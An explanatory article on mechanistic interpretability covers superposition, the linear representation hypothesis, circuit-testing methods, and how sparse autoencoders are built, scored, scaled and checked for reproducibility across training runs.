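# Sparse Autoencoders, Circuit Analysis and Whether Extracted Features Are Real

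## What are features and circuits, and what would make a feature real?

Mechanistic interpretability studies the internal computations of trained neural networks to explain how they get from an input to an output. Developers design the training process, but training itself sets the network's weights, often many billions of them, and leaves no record of what any of them is for. Much of the research uses two families of methods. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that splits a model's internal activity into a large number of parts, many of which people can label. Circuit analysis traces how parts of a model combine to produce one behaviour. Researchers disagree about whether the parts these methods find exist in the model or are artifacts of the method.

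### Inside a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described transformers in terms that later interpretability work adopted. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called its embedding. Each position in the text then has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, a final step turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

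A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP block (for "multilayer perceptron"). Attention heads move information between positions. A head at one token gives weights to the tokens before it, collects a weighted mix of information from their residual streams and adds it to that token's own stream. In "The keys that Maria left on the table", a head can carry the fact that the subject is plural to the position where the model predicts "is" or "are". The MLP block works on one position at a time and contains the neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream and passes it through a nonlinear function. The simplest, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The neuron then adds its output, times one fixed vector, to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part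 2*). The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. An MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Here, an "activation" is the list of numbers that a network computes at one such point for one token. A list of *n* numbers is also an arrow in *n*-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is a fixed pattern of proportions among the numbers. The dot product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, measures how far an activation points along a direction. A single neuron is a direction with all its weight on one entry.

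Individual neurons in an MLP block might line up with meaningful properties, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. There is no similar reason to expect this of the individual entries of the residual stream. One could rotate all the stream's axes and adjust the surrounding weights to match, and the model would behave identically even though every entry of the stream held a different number. Interpretability researchers therefore call the neurons a "privileged basis" and say that the residual stream lacks one.

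### Neurons with several meanings, and directions instead

The simplest arrangement would be for each neuron to represent one property. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) found many such neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, including a family of curve detectors that each cover a different orientation. But they also found a neuron that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimised to excite it showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork rather than a subtle property common to all three. Neurons that respond to unrelated things in this way are called polysemantic. Language models have them too. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) described a neuron in a small language model that responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Connections between such neurons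 are even harder to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space, which may or may not coincide with neurons. If the features have strengths *x*₁, *x*₂, … and directions *W*₁, *W*₂, …, the activation is the sum *x*₁*W*₁ + *x*₂*W*₂ + …. A feature can be a complicated function of the text, but the step from strengths to activation must be linear. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". Another argument is that the next layer can easily use features represented this way, because each of its neurons computes a weighted sum and so can pick out a direction in one step.

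Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent some features as directions, from a strong form, that they represent all features this way. Many examples support the weak form, but there are counterexamples to the strong form, several of which appear in Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. Some language models, for instance, represent the days of the week as points around a circle, which takes two dimensions and has no single axis for "Tuesday-ness".

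An apparent counterexample to linear representation can also disappear when the researcher defines the property differently. In a model trained on Othello move sequences, linear classifiers identified whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 99 per cent when they instead identified whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Results also depend on the test data. One set of word embeddings solved 75 per cent of analogies on one benchmark and under 30 per cent on a larger one. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of linear representation is well defined only for a given model, location within it, definition of the feature and data set. That seems right, and it applies to most claims about SAEs as well.

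### Superposition

If features are directions, a 1,000-dimensional space can fit only 1,000 of them at right angles to one another. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles.

For example, a space of two dimensions can hold three features if only one is active at a time. Each feature gets an arrow of length 1, with 120 degrees between any two arrows, so the dot product of an arrow with itself is 1 and with either of the others is −0.5. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activation is the first arrow, and its dot products with the three arrows give readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the negative readings to 0, leaving the correct answer of 1, 0, 0. When the first and second features are both active at strength 1, the reading for each is 0.5, half the true value,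 because the other adds −0.5 of interference. When all three are active at strength 1, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0.

The scheme therefore helps only if features rarely occur together, which is the case when they are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. Suppose each of the three features occurs independently on 1 per cent of inputs, always at strength 1. Two or more then coincide on about 3 inputs in 10,000. Giving two features an axis each and dropping the third would lose the third feature on 1 input in 100. The triangle's average squared error is about 66 times smaller. If each feature instead occurs on half of all inputs, coincidences are common and the triangle's error is slightly larger than the error from dropping a feature (0.56 against 0.50).

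In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that networks can learn such arrangements through training. Their networks compressed a list of feature strengths *x* into a shorter list *h* = *Wx*, then tried to rebuild it as ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*), where the columns of *W* are the feature directions and *b* is a set of learned offsets. With five features of unequal importance, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network represented the two most important features at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network did not use superposition at any level of sparsity. Real models have room for far more features than these two-dimensional examples, because the number of directions that are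 nearly at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. However, the experiments used tiny networks and artificial data, and the paper calls it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks.

Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because with more features than neurons, some neurons must take part in several features. But polysemantic neurons do not imply superposition. The essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three alternatives, one of which is that features could be at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neurons. Bricken and colleagues give another. In their example, a model has one on-off neuron and four equally common contexts that never occur together, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in one context, the model predicts that token perfectly and guesses among three tokens in the other contexts,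 for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the lower loss and so produces a neuron with two unrelated meanings, even though no directions overlap. In August 2026, superposition was still the working assumption of Turner, Wu and Batson in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, whereas Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread the early evidence for it.

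### Circuits, and ways to test them

A circuit is a small part of a model's computation that researchers think produces one behaviour. In InceptionV1, for example, wheel and window detectors feed into a car detector, and these units and the weights between them form a circuit.

Ablation means switching off part of a model, or fixing it at its average value, to see what changes. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a different run. A researcher might run a model on "The capital of France is" and on "The capital of Italy is", copy one activation from the France run into the Italy run, and check whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations, for instance to make its tone more positive. A probe is a simple classifier trained on activations from labelled examples to test whether it can predict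 some property from those activations.

A probe measures the model without changing it, while the other three techniques intervene. This difference also matters for the linear representation hypothesis. The claim that a linear probe can detect a concept is separate from the claim that adding a vector changes that concept, so a theory has to show that the same direction works for both.

### Why safety researchers want an inventory

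A model's visible behaviour is incomplete evidence about it. Developers and users keep discovering capabilities and faults in models that have been in use for years, and no set of test prompts covers every situation. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that knowledge of a model's internals might allow people to monitor it for signs of dangerous reasoning, edit the mechanisms behind unwanted behaviour, and predict what it will do in situations that nobody has tried. The most ambitious plan, which Smith traces through several proposals, is to list all of a model's features and check whether each is safe. The list would have to be complete, and its entries would have to be things that actually cause the model's behaviour, not just plausible labels.

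### Early history, 2020 to 2023

The programme began with image models in 2020, when Olah and colleagues at OpenAI put forward three claims that they called speculative: features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different models. They worked neuron by neuron and named polysemantic neurons as a major obstacle. At Anthropic in 2021, Elhage and colleagues applied the approach to language models, but only to transformers with at most two layers and no MLP blocks, which they had found much harder to understand. The toy models of 2022 offered a possible reason for the difficulty and suggested a remedy, since mathematicians already had methods for recovering sparse signals from overlapping directions. In October 2023, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on the 512 MLP neurons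 of a one-layer transformer, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions. The idea then spread quickly. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

### Five claims in the word "real"

Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are fundamentally composed of features or whether features are just a convenient description after the fact, and they did not choose between the two. Part of the difficulty is that "feature" has no settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three in their paper on toy models. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad because it makes an arbitrary mixture of cat and car as good a feature as cat. The second, "a property that humans understand", excludes anything a model has learned that people have not yet discovered, such as a regularity in protein chemistry.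 They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admitted that it was slightly circular.

The word "real" covers at least five claims, each of which can be true while the next is false. Suppose a researcher proposes that a direction in a model's residual stream stands for dogs. The researcher may mean that people can label the direction, that it tracks dogs in the data, that the model encodes dogs, that the model uses what it encodes, or that "dog" is a natural unit of the model, meaning that no equally good description would divide the model differently.

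A label can fit the passages on which a direction gives its highest readings and still describe the direction badly. A researcher might collect the top twenty passages, find that they are all about dogs, and label the direction "dogs". Colleagues who look at the same passages might agree. But on the rest of the data, the direction could also read high for wolves, leashes and sausages, and low for most passages about dogs.

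A direction can track dogs even in a network that has learned nothing about them. An untrained transformer with random weights gives every token its own random vector, and in a space with many dimensions such vectors are nearly at right angles. The sum of the vectors for "dog", "puppy" and "terrier" is therefore a direction that gives a high reading for those three words and a low one for nearly all others. The reading follows the topic because a person chose which words to group. For the model to encode dogs, training must have given its activations something in common across dog passages that the identity of the words alone does not supply.

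Suppose a trained model does encode dogs in this sense. Information that one layer writes to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so the dog component can remain in the stream while the model computes something unrelated. If the next word depends only on whether the subject is singular, a probe will still detect the dog component, but deleting it won't change the prediction. So whether a model uses a property it encodes depends on which behaviour we are studying.

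Suppose, finally, that later layers do read the dog component *d*, which raises the probability of "barked", and that the activation is *d* + *g* for a greyhound and *d* + *t* for a terrier. One description of the model has three directions, "dog", "greyhound" and "terrier", with two active at a time. Another has two directions, *G* = *d* + *g* and *T* = *d* + *t*, with one active at a time, each of which raises the probability of "barked". Both descriptions reconstruct every activation exactly and predict the same outputs. So although the model uses *d*, passages about these two breeds give no reason to prefer "dog" to the two breeds as a unit. Passages about a dog of no particular breed might settle it, if the model represents those by *d* alone. Smith makes the same point with shapes in three colours and three forms, which can be described by six directions, one for each colour and each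 form, or by nine, one for each combination. It is also open to dispute whether two such descriptions are rivals. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family whose members differ in which representations they count as the same.

A feature does not have to satisfy every one of these claims in order. Smith gives the example of a program that repeats a step and counts the repetitions. The counter plays an exact part in the computation, but it corresponds to nothing in the input or output, and a person who looked only at the texts that raise it would find no label for it. A network could contain such variables. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, use a definition that combines only two of the claims: a part of a model represents a concept if it is active when the concept appears in the input,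 and if changing the part changes the concept's role in the model's predictions.

Different kinds of test bear on the five claims:

| Claim | Test that bears on it |
|---|---|
| People can label it | Show the same active passages to several people or models separately and compare their labels |
| It tracks something in the data | Use the label to predict activity on new text, including weak activity and cases written to mislead; count false alarms and misses |
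| The model encodes it | Repeat the whole analysis on the same architecture with random weights, or on the embeddings alone |
| The model uses it | Ablate, patch or steer it, and compare the effect with that of equal changes to other directions |
| It is a natural unit | Vary the random starting point, the size of the dictionary and the method; search for a different description that fits as well |

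The seven arguments that Olah and colleagues offered for curve detectors cover much of this range. Four concern whether the neurons track curves, and they use images optimised to excite the neurons, photographs that excite them, drawn curves and rotated images. The fifth uses the weights leading into the neurons to show how the network computes the property, and the sixth uses the units that take input from them to show that the network uses the property. For the seventh, the group set the weights of replacement neurons by hand and obtained much the same behaviour. Few features since have been tested this thoroughly, because a method that returns millions of candidates leaves little time for each.

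The usual shortcut is to have a language model write the labels. Ronge and colleagues point out that such labels are based only on where a candidate feature is active, not on how it influences what the model does. Probes have a similar limit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, describes the general error as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim. Its example is citing the fact that a concept can be decoded from activations as evidence that the network computes it.

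Interventions test more directly whether the model uses a feature, but they can give false negatives and false positives. Ablating a feature that the model uses may change nothing because a second pathway takes over, and a steering vector may change behaviour by a route that the model does not take on its own. The claim that a feature is a natural unit is the hardest to test, because it requires comparing the feature with every alternative description, including those that nobody has written down. Finding the same unit in a second run is some evidence for the claim. Agreement between different methods is stronger evidence, because a bias built into one method would recur in every run of that method.

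## How does a sparse autoencoder extract and label features?

If the superposition hypothesis is right, each activation is a sum of a few feature directions from a very large set. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover that set from activations alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to 1990s research on sparse coding, which represented signals such as images as combinations of a few elements from a learned dictionary.

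### Collecting activations

Researchers first choose one point in the model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer, and record the activation there for every token in a large body of text. An SAE trained on these recordings describes only that point. Recording even one layer of a large model takes substantial engineering. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, by the company Goodfire, describes recording one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, for 3 billion tokens. The compressed activations filled about 33 terabytes. The recording would have taken about a year at 100 tokens per second, but it takes six hours with modified inference software and ten machines of eight GPUs each.

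The SAE then receives the activations one at a time, in shuffled order. It has no access to the text or to neighbouring tokens, so it can detect that a sentence is in French only if the model's attention heads have already moved that information into the activation it receives.

### Encoder, latents, decoder and loss

Call the activation *x*, a list of *n* numbers. The SAE turns it into a longer list *z* and then tries to rebuild it:

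*z* = *f*(W_enc *x* + *b*)

*x̂* = W_dec *z* + *b′*

The first line is the encoder. W_enc is a matrix with one row for each of the *m* latents, where *m* is usually many times larger than *n*. The encoder takes the dot product of each row with *x* and adds a learned offset from *b*, which gives one number per latent. It then applies the function *f*, which in the original design is a ReLU that changes negative numbers to 0. The result, *z*, holds the value of every latent, and a latent is active if its value is above 0. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction in activation space, and the columns together form the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, sums the results, and adds *b′*, a fixed list of *n* numbers, to produce the reconstruction, *x̂*.

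As a small example, the three arrows at 120 degrees to one another can be both the rows of the encoder and the columns of the decoder, with all offsets at 0. If the activation is the first arrow, the encoder turns its two numbers into three latents, 1, 0 and 0. Only the first latent is active, and the decoder returns the first arrow exactly.

Training adjusts both matrices and both sets of offsets to reduce the loss:

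loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ)

The first part is the squared error, the sum of the squared differences between the entries of *x* and *x̂*. The second part is the sum of the latents' values multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives sparser latents and a worse reconstruction. Without this penalty, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways. The sum of the values is a substitute for L0, the number of active latents, which researchers would prefer to penalise directly. L0 changes in whole steps, so it has no slope for training to follow. The directions also need a fixed length of 1. Otherwise, training could halve every latent's value and double every direction's length, which would halve the penalty and leave the reconstruction unchanged.

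The encoder is deliberately simple. Finding the sparsest combination of directions that produces a given activation is intractable in general. Slower algorithms can approximate it better than an SAE does, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these algorithms might recover features that the model itself cannot access. An SAE's encoder computes weighted sums followed by a ReLU, much as an MLP block does, so a later layer could probably extract any feature the encoder can, though it may not actually do so.

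The loss can also favor one description over another for reasons unrelated to the model. In the earlier example, a greyhound's activation is *d* + *g* and a terrier's is *d* + *t*. If *d*, *g* and *t* each have length 1 and are at right angles, a dictionary with the directions "dog", "greyhound" and "terrier" needs two latents with a value of 1 for either breed, for a sum of 2. A dictionary with one direction per breed needs a single latent with a value of about 1.41. Both reconstructions are exact, but the second dictionary has the lower penalty, whether the penalty is the sum of the values or the number of active latents. Training will therefore tend to produce the two breed directions even if later layers use only *d*.

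### Shrinkage and the newer designs

Penalising the latents' values also makes them too small, an effect called shrinkage. Suppose that an activation has size 2 along one dictionary direction and no other component, so the correct value of *z* is 2. The loss is (2 − *z*)² + λ*z*. Its slope is −2(2 − *z*) + λ, which is zero at *z* = 2 − λ/2. With λ = 0.4, the loss is lowest at *z* = 1.8, where it is 0.04 + 0.72 = 0.76, compared with 0.80 at *z* = 2. The shortfall of 0.2 is the same for larger activations, and any activation of size 0.2 or less gives *z* = 0.

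In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) tested trained SAEs for shrinkage. They kept the dictionary and the choice of active latents fixed, then searched for the activation values that gave the lowest error. For ReLU SAEs, these were higher on average than the encoder's own values, as expected if shrinkage had lowered the encoder's values. Correcting them closed only part of the gap to the group's newer design, so shrinkage was not the only problem.

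Another problem is that a ReLU's offset affects both whether a latent is active and its value. Suppose an encoder's reading is 2 when a feature is present, but interference from other features makes it 0.3 when the feature is absent. A ReLU keeps the false 0.3. Lowering the offset by 0.3 removes it but also reduces the true reading to 1.7. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues gave each latent its own learned threshold. The resulting function, JumpReLU, sets readings below the threshold to 0 and leaves those above it unchanged, so a threshold of 0.5 would return exactly 0 and 2. Their loss penalises L0 itself. Moving a threshold slightly affects only the activations whose readings are close to it, so they get around the missing slope by using those readings to estimate how the average loss would change.

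Gao and colleagues used a simpler method, TopK, which keeps the *k* largest readings and sets the rest to 0. The loss is then the squared error alone, and the researcher sets L0 directly instead of searching for the λ that produces it. But every token gets the same number of active latents, no matter how much the model represents there. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch instead. With 4,096 activations and *k* = 32, BatchTopK keeps the 131,072 largest readings in the batch, regardless of which activations they come from. Some activations ended up with one active latent and others with more than 80. Outside training there may be no batch, so BatchTopK uses a fixed threshold estimated from earlier batches.

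It's hard to say which design reconstructs best. Gao and colleagues found TopK the best of those they tried. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that JumpReLU matched or slightly beat TopK on Gemma 2 9B. Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK beat both TopK and JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small, but on a Gemma model smaller than 9B it beat JumpReLU on one measure and mostly did worse on another. Each group was testing its own design, and the differences were modest.

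All of these designs still favour using fewer active latents, which can distort general concepts. Since every dog is an animal, an SAE can use one fewer active latent by switching "animal" off whenever "dog" is on and adding the animal direction to the dog latent. The "animal" latent then stays off for some animals without an obvious reason. Researchers call this absorption. *A is for Absorption* (2024) reproduced it in a BatchTopK SAE trained on artificial data with 12 known features, one of which occurred only alongside another, so removing the penalty on latents' values does not eliminate absorption.

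Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address it by training several nested dictionaries at once. The first few thousand latents, for example, have to reconstruct the activation on their own, then a larger group that includes them does the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. The loss adds up the errors of all the groups. In the example of the two breeds, a small group might have room for only one dog latent. Its error is lowest if that latent's direction is shared by both breeds, so training favors a general "dog" latent there and can leave the individual breeds to the larger groups. The extra constraints cannot improve the best reconstruction available to the full dictionary, and may worsen it. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* page credits Matryoshka training with helping SAEs find more useful concepts. The researcher still chooses the group sizes, however, and no measurement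 of the model determines what they should be.

Large dictionaries also waste capacity on dead latents, which no longer activate on any input. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90 per cent of latents die when they did nothing to prevent it. To reduce this, they initialised each encoder row as a copy of the matching dictionary direction and added a small loss term that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. Only 7 per cent of latents in their largest SAE were dead. Other latents are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and people find these harder to interpret.

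### How latents get their labels

Training produces numbered, unnamed latents. To label one, researchers collect passages in which it is strongly active and ask a language model to describe briefly what they have in common. A researcher who already has a concept in mind can instead search for latents that match it. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which describes SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models, explains how to compare each latent's average value on texts with and without a property and pick the latents with the largest difference.

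A language model is then used again to test the label. It receives the description and a shuffled list of passages, and predicts which passages activate the latent. The automated interpretability score measures how well it does this. In an older version, from OpenAI in 2023, the model predicts the latent's value on every token, and these predictions are compared with the real values.

Such scores can be high even when a label is much too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", for which the label "stop" scored well under the older method. Suppose that 100 passages in a corpus contain "stop" and the unit is active on five of them. If a test uses those five passages and five random ones that happen not to contain the word, the label gets a perfect score. Its recall, the share of the unit's active passages that fit the label, is 100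 per cent, but its precision, the share of passages fitting the label on which the unit is active, is only 5 per cent. Larger dictionaries make the problem worse, because their latents are narrower and leave more room for labels that are too broad. A fairer test would include near misses, such as passages that contain "stop" without "don't" or "can't" before it.

Measuring precision for labels in ordinary English takes a lot of computation, so Gao and colleagues also tried a cruder kind of label, a pattern of tokens with wildcards. A program trims a passage to the shortest ending that still activates the latent, then checks which of the remaining tokens it can replace. One latent's pattern had 97 per cent precision and 56 per cent recall, while another's had 6 per cent precision and 5 per cent recall. Gao and colleagues then used the patterns to predict the latents' values, decoded the predictions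 and ran GPT-2 Small on the result. The model predicted text better than it would have if the labels had explained only pairs of adjacent tokens. That is a weak baseline, but the test is good because labels that are too broad or too narrow both make the model's predictions worse.

Labels usually come from a latent's strongest activations, but its weaker activations can look different. Gao and colleagues reported that a large fraction of randomly chosen activations, especially in GPT-4, were not yet adequately monosemantic (consistent with a single meaning).

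### Measures of quality

Researchers commonly use three measures to evaluate SAEs. L0, the average number of active latents, measures sparsity. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the SAE's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average activation. If the SAE's error is 2 and guessing the average gives an error of 10, the explained variance is 80 per cent. To measure added prediction loss, researchers replace the real activation with the reconstruction, let the model finish its computation and record how much worse it predicts the next token.

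A dictionary can do perfectly on all three measures and still be useless. Gao and colleagues point out that an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own latent. It would reconstruct everything with an L0 of 1, but it would be a list of examples with no structure. The automated interpretability score partly guards against this, but a high score doesn't rule out that a network with random weights would score just as high.

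Sparse probing tests whether an SAE has found the properties people expect. Gao and colleagues assembled 61 data sets of text labelled for properties such as sentiment and language. For each data set, they trained a simple classifier on every latent separately and kept the best. TopK latents generally did better than ReLU latents, and both did much better than individual entries of the residual stream. But the choice of data sets reflects a view of which features are natural, and a model may use different ones.

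Researchers can also test latents by editing them and seeing how the model's answers change, which goes beyond checking what the latents detect. RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about things such as cities, tests whether an edit can change one attribute without changing the others. For example, a researcher might edit the latents that seem to encode which country Paris is in, then check that the model now places Paris in Japan but answers other questions about the city as before.

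In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) compared SAEs with a feature dictionary built by hand. They used sentences of the form "When Mary and John went to the store ...", which GPT-2 Small should complete with "Mary". They could build the dictionary because they knew the names and their order in every sentence. For instance, the direction for "Mary is the recipient" is the average activation over sentences where this is true minus the average over all sentences. Some SAEs trained on activations from the same task allowed edits about as effective as those from the handmade dictionary. This shows that an SAE can separate attributes without labels for them, at least on sentences that vary in only a few ways.

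These measures often disagree, and the field has no accepted way to combine them. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) reports that there is no consensus on what makes a reliable measure of SAE quality. In its results, a higher L0 and a larger dictionary improved reconstruction but had little effect on interpretability scores.

### Scale

Dictionaries became more than 200 times as large within a year of the first ones for a small language model. Since then, growth has come from training dictionaries on more layers and more models.

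| Year | Language model | Points covered | Latents in each dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | One-layer transformer (Bricken and colleagues) | The 512 MLP neurons | 512 to 131,072 |
| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet (Anthropic) | One layer | Up to 34 million, of which 12 million were alive |
| 2024 | GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) | One layer, five-sixths of the way through | Up to 16 million |
| 2025 | Five Gemma 3 models, 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall and colleagues) | Three points in every layer | About 16,000 to 256,000; up to 1 million at four depths |
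| 2026 | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7 billion to 35 billion parameters (*Qwen-Scope*) | The residual stream in every layer | About 32,000 to 128,000 |

Anyone can download the Gemma and Qwen dictionaries. Gemma Scope 2 uses JumpReLU SAEs with Matryoshka training on each layer's attention output, MLP output and residual stream. It also has versions for chat models and includes transcoders, which approximate what an MLP block computes. Goodfire has trained SAEs on much larger models. It released SAEs for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and later trained one on Kimi K2 Thinking.

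A bigger dictionary lists more concepts, partly because it often splits one broad latent into several narrow ones, so the number of latents is a poor estimate of the number of features in a model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team wrote in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it had deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs, even as it released its largest set of them.

### What the dictionary leaves out

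The error term is the difference between an activation and its reconstruction, *x* − *x̂*. It contains everything the dictionary missed, and it has no labels. To test whether it matters, Makelov and colleagues replace an activation with the average activation plus the error term, which deletes everything the SAE captured. If the model still performs the task better than with the average alone, the error term contains information needed for the task.

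The usual way of scoring reconstructions can make their errors look small. Many papers report how much of the model's performance a reconstruction preserves, on a scale where 0 means setting the activation to zero and 100 per cent means leaving it alone. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents scored 98.2 per cent on GPT-4. But setting the residual stream to zero makes a model's predictions very bad. If that raised the prediction loss from 2 to 12, a score of 98.2 per cent would still allow an added loss of 0.18, and an improvement of that size can take a great deal of training. The group therefore also measured the error by how much compute it would take to train a model that predicted as badly as GPT-4 did with the reconstruction in place at a single layer. This was 10 per cent of GPT-4's own training compute.

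Larger dictionaries reduce the error, though perhaps not to zero. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula for the error to their GPT-4 SAEs. With 32 active latents, it implies that about 42 per cent of the variance is unexplained with a dictionary of 131,072 latents, about 30 per cent with 16 million, and about 20 per cent even with unlimited latents. The last figure extrapolates far beyond the data, but the formula fitted substantially better when it included a minimum error above zero. This remaining error could be noise, or it could be structure that sparse sums of directions cannot capture efficiently.

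Some of the loss may also come from training on squared error, which weights each part of an activation by its size, whatever its effect on the output. A small component that decides the next word therefore counts for little. For some of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, McDougall and colleagues added a short final stage of training that also penalises changes in the model's predictions. This can make the reconstruction better at preserving those predictions, but the latents no longer just describe the activations, because training has also adjusted them to produce the right output.

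Other features, such as the circle of weekdays, need more than one direction. Suppose Monday is at 0 degrees, Tuesday at about 51 degrees, and so on. An SAE could reconstruct the circle with four latents, one for each end of the horizontal and vertical axes, since latents cannot be negative. The latent for the right-hand end would have a value of 1 on Monday and 0.62 on Sunday and Tuesday, and a label such as "early in the week" would not explain that it encodes position along the horizontal axis. Tuesday would need two latents, with values of 0.62 and 0.78. Alternatively, the SAE could use seven latents, one per day, each with a value of 1. This dictionary has a lower penalty and its labels would be excellent. However, "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" would look like separate items, and only the angle between their directions would show that they are neighbours.

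Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* similarly argues that a single line gives only a partial view of a curved structure, so researchers have to study groups of latents together. The error term will not reveal the problem, because both dictionaries reconstruct all seven days exactly. Missing the circle matters if the model computes with the circle itself, for instance by making three-sevenths of a turn from Friday to find the day three days later. Goodfire researchers have found a mechanism of this general kind in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B, which adds numbers by manipulating circular representations of them.

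## Do different autoencoders find the same features?

SAE training starts from random weights. If the latents correspond to features of the model, a second run on the same activations with different starting weights should produce the same latents, perhaps in a different order. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) calls this a "bare minimum" requirement, because two runs that produce different latents cannot both have found the true features.

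### Changing only the random start

To compare two SAEs, researchers first have to pair up their latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. They measured cosine similarity, the dot product of two directions after scaling each to length 1, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They ran the algorithm once on the encoder rows and once on the dictionary directions. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees but is far above chance, since two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions typically have a similarity within about 0.04 of zero.

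Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on one MLP block of Pythia 160M, a small model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared 42 per cent of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 per cent. When they trained nine SAEs on the Pythia block, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap fell with larger dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training.

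Some of the unmatched latents had good labels. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label predicted its activity with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words. So a single run misses latents that people would find meaningful.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. They compared only the dictionary directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. 52 per cent of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. Longer training shrank the unstable group, which levelled off at about 8 per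 cent after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable latents contribute less to the model's predictions. Since they are active less than half as often as stable ones, the group switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still damaged both the reconstruction and the next-token predictions much more. The word "substring" also appeared in 39 per cent of the labels for unstable latents, compared with 11 per cent for stable ones.

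The unstable latents still have some structure as a group. Their directions occupy roughly the same part of activation space in every run, and that part is smaller than the one the stable latents occupy. Suppose a model has 20 features whose directions all lie in one plane. An SAE can find the plane, but it can place its latents' directions within that plane in many ways, so different runs end with different directions. Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed on artificial data that this is enough to produce unstable latents, though it may not explain every case in real models.

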